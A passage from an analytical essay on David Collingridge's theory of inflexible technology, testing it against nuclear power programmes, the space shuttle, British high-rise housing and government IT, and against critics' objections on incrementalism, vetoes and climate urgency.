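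In "Hedging and flexing" (1983), Collingridge contrasted two strategies for choosing under ignorance. Hedging means preparing for a particular outcome, such as a shortage, while flexing means keeping the ability to respond to whatever happens. Hedging requires knowing what to prepare for, which someone choosing under ignorance may not know. A large power station protects an electricity authority against a shortage but leaves it more exposed to a design fault or a collapse in demand.

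The circle also undermines the planners' evidence. Expected-utility calculations usually assume that the chooser's action does not affect how probable each state of the world is, but building the station makes growth in demand more likely. A forecast that the planners helped to make true has not passed a test in Popper's sense.

Growth in demand is not harmful in itself, though. A family that replaces its coal fire with cheap electric heating may be better off. The hedging circle produces a mistake only if people could have got the same benefit at a lower cost, and showing that requires evidence about each case.

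### What the nuclear programmes cost to change

Collingridge's *Technology in the Policy Process* examines decisions to introduce nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France. It also covers the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. He returned to the American and British programmes in *Lessons of Nuclear Power*, a 1984 article in *Energy Policy*. He found that mistakes in these programmes were hard to correct because reactors were large, expensive and slow to build, and depended on special facilities such as uranium enrichment plants. Collingridge judged the breeder even less flexible and wanted research and development on it to stop. He also rejected the argument that countries should develop nuclear power as a hedge against future energy shortages.

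In 1965 Britain chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor over the American pressurised water reactor, one of its most criticised decisions. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* recounts that the economist David Henderson later judged it one of the British government's biggest policy errors. The first station ordered, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983. Britain had ordered several more before any of them produced power, so it could not learn from the first before committing to the others. Henderson criticised the choice of reactor, and a supporter of nuclear power could reply that the American design would have worked. Collingridge's argument explains why choosing the wrong design was so expensive.

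American companies did manage to stop, but at great expense. In the mid-1980s, The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* described high costs, court fights and cancellations. Within one year, companies had abandoned plants in Indiana, Ohio, Texas and Washington. Elsewhere the technology was still spreading. The world had 342 nuclear plants in 26 countries, and another 146 were under construction. Reactors supplied about half of the electricity in France and Belgium. A country that depends so heavily on reactors can stop ordering new ones fairly easily, but replacing the ones it has would take many years.

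France is the hardest case for Collingridge, because its reactors had the features he warned about and its programme seemed to succeed. Resources' *French Lessons* observes that American plants cost more than French ones but were often thought less safe, and it warns against explaining the difference by any single political or economic factor. Collingridge could reasonably answer that the French programme was a large gamble even if it paid off. But if failures support his theory and successes do not count against it, the theory is hard to refute, which is a problem for a follower of Popper. A fairer test would compare how often flexible and inflexible projects go wrong, and how much they lose when they do.

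Britain's later experience complicates his case further. According to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, Britain had built more nuclear power stations by 1965 than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined. Officials approved them in months, and builders regularly finished them in under five years. Hinkley Point C will take at least 13 years to build and go £17 billion over budget. Its electricity will cost six times as much per unit as electricity from a modern South Korean station or an early British reactor. Hinkley Point C supports Collingridge's warning about how much money a single project can put at risk, but the early British stations show that nuclear fission alone does not make a station slow to build or very expensive.

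Collingridge concluded that governments should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps and revise along the way. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted this rule to govern ordinary politics, and did not think that a special method of assessment would be enough.

However, a government may choose a technology even when it knows the technology is inflexible. Large, expensive stations suit a state that wants central control over energy, and complicated ones give experts and administrators secure work. Some of the features that made nuclear power hard to correct therefore made it attractive to the people who chose it. These features can also make monitoring harder. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, notes that nuclear power tends to encourage secrecy, central authority and decisions by technical experts. He adds that earlier fears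 of a wholly authoritarian "nuclear state" proved largely overblown.

### Safety and reversibility

Parson says that Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of the dilemma, but Parson himself counts it among the successes of risk management. Because nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a rare and complicated accident, engineers built several layers of protection into the equipment, operating procedures and training, so that one failure would not lead to a disaster. It helped that there were few plants to watch, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle.

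By his figures, nuclear accidents have killed fewer people than pollution from coal. Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The projection for Fukushima in 2011 also rounds to zero, although the evacuation led to about 50 deaths among ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people in 1986 or shortly afterwards, and experts project about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Three accidents like Chernobyl every year would kill about 12,100 people, which is fewer than coal pollution killed in the United States that year.

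Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters. He also regards nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons as serious unresolved risks. Even so, his evidence counts against the idea that people could not control the danger of reactor accidents once the technology was established. It does not affect Collingridge's argument about money, which is that even a reactor that never harms anyone is an expensive mistake if nobody needs its electricity.

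The safety measures may make economic mistakes harder to correct. Extra protective equipment adds to the capital an owner loses by closing a plant, and Parson accepts that nuclear systems may include some precautions that cost too much. He also observes that people learn more about the risks when designs remain stable or standardised. But a country that builds only one design has fewer alternatives if that design turns out to be a bad choice.

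Bergen considers a technology reversible only if people can stop developing and deploying it and can undo its undesirable effects. The American cancellations show that companies could stop building reactors if they accepted the losses. Undoing the effects is harder, because high-level waste needs management for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Collingridge's economic argument mainly concerns the ability to stop. Parson's record of accidents has little bearing on either condition, because it measures the harm reactors did while they were running.

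### Johnston's objection

The changes in British construction times are relevant to a criticism Ron Johnston made in 1984. Genus and Stirling count him among the critics who thought Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, as if a technology developed by itself and society then tried to control it from outside. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply somewhat defensive, and think it important to connect inflexible technologies with the closed dealings between policymakers and large firms that promote them.

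Collingridge's own work gives him a good defence against Johnston's objection, because entrenchment, dogmatism and the hedging circle all describe what people and institutions do. The objection is stronger against his list of the features that mark a technology as inflexible. He treated a long lead time as a property of nuclear power, but Britain once built reactors in under five years and later needed more than twice as long. Anyone who uses his list therefore has to ask how much of a delay comes from the reactor and how much from the organisations that license, finance and build it.

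## Large technologies and learning by small steps

In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge studied other technologies besides nuclear power. According to Genus and Stirling, these were system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He thought four features marked a technology as inflexible: a long lead time, large units, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure.

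### Four signs of inflexibility

A long lead time delays learning. If an agency orders one unit of a new technology every year, and each unit takes *L* years to build and another *T* years of operation for its faults to appear, the agency will have ordered *L* + *T* units before it learns anything from the first. That is twelve units if building takes ten years and faults appear after two, but three if building takes two years and faults appear after one.

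Large units reduce the number of trials. A city that rehouses 10,000 people in twenty small estates can ask the first tenants what they dislike before it designs the next estate, but a city that builds one huge estate finds out only after everything is built. When capital costs are high, most of the money is spent before any results come in. Special infrastructure, such as a launch pad or a uranium enrichment plant, has few other uses, so its owners lose that investment too if they abandon the technology.

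The four features tend to occur together, because a bigger unit usually takes longer to build and needs more facilities of its own. People can see all four in a plan before they know what will go wrong, which strengthens Collingridge's answer to Croy. But like the rule about fixed costs, the features mainly help people identify mistaken investments, and they would not have helped anyone foresee the harm from leaded petrol.

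### The space shuttle

After the moon landings, the American space agency NASA wanted to build space stations and send people to Mars. President Nixon refused, which left the shuttle as the only crewed programme NASA could hope for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, describes how NASA then had to find a new reason to build the shuttle.

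NASA argued that a reusable vehicle could launch satellites cheaply if it carried all government and commercial payloads, which would mean about 50 flights a year. To reach that number, NASA needed the Department of Defense as a customer. The department wanted a large cargo bay and a craft that could return to its launch site after one orbit, so the shuttle needed big wings and a stronger heat shield. The White House budget office limited the development budget to a little over $5 billion. NASA gave up its plan for a fully reusable vehicle and chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate.

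At the start of 1972, NASA promised shuttle flights at $7.7 million each. Nixon approved the programme that January, mainly because it would create jobs in important states in an election year and keep Americans in space.

The first shuttle flew in 1981, three years late. NASA had tested the main parts separately on the ground but had never sent a shuttle into orbit without a crew. President Reagan declared the shuttle operational after four flights. By the end of 1985, NASA needed an average of 67 days to prepare a shuttle for its next flight, instead of the 10 it had projected. It had never flown more than nine missions in a year, and each cost more than $140 million, seven times the original promise after adjusting for inflation. Development had gone only 15 per cent over budget, so the programme would have looked like a success if judged on that figure alone.

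The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke up in flight in 1986 and 2003, killing fourteen people in all. In *Space Shuttle Costs*, Pielke (2011) puts total spending on the shuttle up to 2010 at more than $192 billion in 2010 prices, or about $1.5 billion for each of its 131 flights. His yearly figures show that NASA saved little by not flying. It spent $4.0 billion in 2002, when it flew five missions, and $5.0 billion in 2004, when it was dealing with the loss of Columbia and flew none. Most of the cost was evidently fixed, and Collingridge advised people to avoid fixed costs.

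### High-rise housing

British tower blocks fit the four signs less closely. A block takes far less time to build than a space shuttle, and councils built many of them. In *Friends in high places*, Scott (2020) reconstructs the decisions from ministry and Treasury files that earlier studies had not used.

Conservative governments in the 1950s wanted to keep city residents from moving to the suburbs and countryside. Scott argues that their main reason was electoral, because the families who moved out were likely to vote Labour. In 1956 Parliament introduced a subsidy that rose with the height of the building, so that councils received almost three times as much for a flat in a fifteen-storey block as for a house. In the 1960s ministers of both parties promoted "system building", in which workers assembled blocks from factory-made concrete parts. In a 1965 circular, the Labour government warned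 councils that their permission to borrow would depend partly on how much they used such methods. A few national contractors dominated the work, and some of their agents bribed councillors and officials.

High flats were expensive from the start. In 1964–65 the average tender was £3,159 per flat in blocks of four or more storeys and £2,045 in lower ones. Even after the larger subsidy for high flats, councils paid more for each one than for a low flat.

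On 16 May 1968, two months after builders completed the 22-storey Ronan Point in east London, a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor brought down one corner of the building and killed four people. The inquiry blamed a weakness in the building system. At least 1,893 other blocks, containing 127,585 homes, needed strengthening, at a cost of about £30 million. The government offered to pay 40 per cent of the cost for blocks of more than six storeys, and later raised its share to half. Councils got nothing from the contractors, and had to pay some of them to strengthen blocks they had built.

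The £30 million, which excludes lost rent and new gas appliances, comes to about £235 per home, or 7 per cent of the average tender for a high flat. Correcting the structural fault was therefore fairly cheap. It was much harder to correct the decision to house families in towers. Many blocks were damp, their lifts often failed, and parents could not watch young children playing outside. The government had approved the building systems on the basis that they would last 60 years, but by the 1980s councils were demolishing blocks.

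This case shows that building many similar units does not guarantee learning. Councils repeated the same mistake in hundreds of blocks before anyone discovered the weakness in the first. Once the government wanted to stop, it could do so quickly. It abolished the extra subsidy for each storey above the sixth in 1967, and the number of system-built flats in blocks of five or more storeys fell from over 20,000 that year to 752 in 1971.

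Scott also objects to calling the policy a "mistake", because it achieved what its sponsors wanted. Ministry officials knew by 1954 that high flats were unsuitable for children, and in 1957 Birmingham's housing manager reported that 80 per cent of prospective tenants would rather have a house. Ignorance therefore explains the fault at Ronan Point much better than it explains the programme as a whole, whose other problems would have needed a political remedy.

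### Computers for social security

Collingridge and the political scientist Helen Margetts tested his criteria outside heavy engineering in *Can Government Information-Systems Be Inflexible Technology* (1994), an article about the computerisation of Britain's social security system. They concluded that large government computing projects can meet the criteria for inflexible technology, but that nothing about information technology makes this inevitable. They argued that more flexible alternatives were always available and gave examples from public and private organisations.

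Software could become inflexible if it is introduced in one large step. A ministry that orders one national system for every benefit may wait years to see it work, and by then it will have moved its records and retrained its staff. It could instead computerise one benefit in a few offices, perhaps with the same computers, and fix what the clerks complain about before moving on to the next benefit.

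This conclusion also helps to answer Johnston, because it attributes much of the inflexibility to how an organisation buys and builds technology. Later reformers gave similar advice. *System Error*, a report by Magee, Stephen and colleagues for the Institute for Government, a British research organisation, recommended that government build IT on shared "platforms" and use "agile" methods. Agile developers release software in short stages and revise it as people use it.

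### Lindblom and the sharing of power

Collingridge took much of the political side of his remedy from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), Lindblom argued that governments cannot compare every possible policy and should not pretend to. Instead, they should compare a few options close to what they already do, try one, and revise it. This approach is called incrementalism, and its small steps can add up to a large change.

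Genus and Stirling stress that Lindblom's incrementalism also depends on who takes part. People with different interests object to different things and adjust to each other's objections, which helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. For instance, if a town reroutes its buses, shopkeepers, night-shift nurses and parents will each notice problems the planners missed.

Collingridge went further than consultation in *The Management of Scale*, where he wrote that learning by trial and error needs coordination between "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". A government can consult a group that has no veto and then ignore it, as councils ignored the tenants who wanted houses. If the tenants could have blocked the towers, councils would have had to offer them something else, perhaps a single block to try out first. Groups with a veto are also likely to refuse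 any project that would ruin them if a forecast proved wrong, so sharing power this way should favour smaller commitments.

### Intelligent trial and error

Critics complained that incrementalism was aimless, conservative and useful only for a limited range of problems. Collingridge and the American political scientist Edward Woodhouse responded in a 1993 chapter, "Incrementalism, intelligent trial-and-error, and political decision theory". The phrase "intelligent trial and error" probably came from Woodhouse, who had used "sophisticated trial and error" in the title of a 1988 chapter.

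The new phrase shifts attention from the size of the steps to whether anyone learns from them. A government can take small steps for years and learn nothing if it collects no data or moves too fast for problems to appear. Lung cancer from asbestos took some twenty years to develop, so a factory owner who expanded cautiously every year would still have exposed a generation of workers before seeing the harm. Someone also has to pay for the monitoring, and the people in charge need a reason to act on the results.

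In a 1996 chapter on managing technological risk, Collingridge added diversity to flexibility. He thought people who are deeply ignorant of a technology's consequences need resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, and that flexibility and diversity both help to provide it. Flexibility lets people abandon a technology that disappoints them, and diversity gives them something else to use. For example, NASA had a backlog of 44 commercial launch orders by the end of 1985, and then it lost the space shuttle Challenger. Satellite owners could turn to another rocket, Ariane, only because European governments had decided in 1973 to develop their own.

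Diversity mainly makes the worst outcome less likely. Suppose each of two housing systems has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes its buildings useless. A council that uses one system for all its homes has a 10 per cent chance of losing them all and having nowhere to house its tenants. If it divides its homes equally between the two systems, and the faults are independent, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing them all and an 18 per cent chance of losing half. The expected loss is 10 per cent of the homes either way.

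### When large units are cheaper

One objection to Collingridge is that large units often cost less for what they produce. Neither the shuttle nor the tower blocks delivered the savings that their supporters promised. Shuttle flights would have been cheap only at a launch rate that NASA never came close to reaching, and high flats cost more than low ones. These cases show that planners can be too optimistic about economies of scale, but they offer little guidance on what to do when the economies are real.

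Dams are a harder case. *The Management of Scale* criticises large irrigation schemes, whereas *Development and Large Dams* (2012) argues that developing countries have "really no other choice" than to use large dams and should concentrate on running them better. A country that gets most of its rain in a few months has to store a lot of water, and small reservoirs may not hold enough. Collingridge's criteria can still help such a country decide what to build first and how far to let farmers and cities come to depend on one reservoir, but it may have no small alternative.

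Some small technologies have since done very well. Watson (2001), in *Constructing Success in the Electric Power Industry*, found that flexibility helped the combined-cycle gas turbine become the power industry's preferred technology. This kind of plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive another. Solar panels are a more extreme example. Factories make them by the million, buyers can install a few or a few thousand, and their price fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Both examples support Collingridge, but people discuss them now because they succeeded, so they can't show how often small units beat large ones.

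### Catastrophe and urgency

Trial and error does not work if the first error is a catastrophe. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Woodhouse proposed that regulators start with strong protection against the worst outcome they can imagine and relax it as they learn. American biologists did roughly this with genetic engineering in the 1970s. They paused some experiments and then worked under strict containment rules, which the government loosened as evidence of safety accumulated.

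This works for dangers that somebody has imagined, but Collingridge was most concerned about those nobody had imagined. His advice to start small still limits many unimagined disasters, because a fault in one building cannot bring down 2,000 buildings. It doesn't help with something that can spread on its own, such as a new virus, because one small release could be enough to cause a disaster.

Genus and Stirling think climate change raises serious questions for incrementalism because it seems to require fast change on a very large scale. They say small steps can sometimes add up to radical change, but admit that "the tension still remains".

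A programme can be fast without using large units, because many factories and installers can work at once. But hurrying removes the pause between one trial and the next, and the tower blocks show how dangerous losing that pause can be. A government in a hurry therefore has more reason to back several designs, so that one hidden fault does not affect them all.

The advice to wait for results is also harder to apply to climate policy, for economic reasons. Grubb (2024) argues that more effort is needed now because the energy system is slow to change, and that early investment makes later cuts in emissions cheaper because unit costs fall as production grows. Solar panels did become cheaper this way, but governments had to subsidise them for years while they were expensive. Genus and Stirling think Collingridge's approach implies that the state should avoid "gold plating" its favourite technologies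 with subsidies and should be wary of picking winners. Applied strictly, this advice could have stopped solar power before it became cheap. A subsidy is easier to defend on Collingridge's terms if the government pays it for each small unit and can end it quickly, as Britain did with high flats.

### Vetoes and the people affected

Giving every group a veto can protect old mistakes as well as prevent new ones. With formal vetoes, the makers of leaded petrol could have blocked its phase-out as easily as doctors could have blocked its original sale. Entrenchment makes this worse by increasing the number of groups that would veto a change. Programmes could instead lapse unless every group agreed to renew them, so that a veto would end a policy rather than preserve it. But any group could then threaten to end a useful programme unless the others met its demands.

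The shuttle raises a further doubt. NASA, the Department of Defense and the budget office each had enough power to wreck the programme, and Collingridge recommended a similar division of power. Their bargaining produced a vehicle that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described as "designed to be all things to all people", and the board thought the added complexity made it riskier. Collingridge could answer that they bargained once, over a forecast, when they should have bargained repeatedly over the results of small trials. That is a fair defence, but it means that vetoes alone do not produce small steps.

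He also left open who should have a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect before it affects them. The children who would grow up in the tower blocks had not been born when Parliament passed the subsidy in 1956. Prospective tenants were easier to find, and Birmingham knew what most of them wanted, but they still had no power over what the council built.
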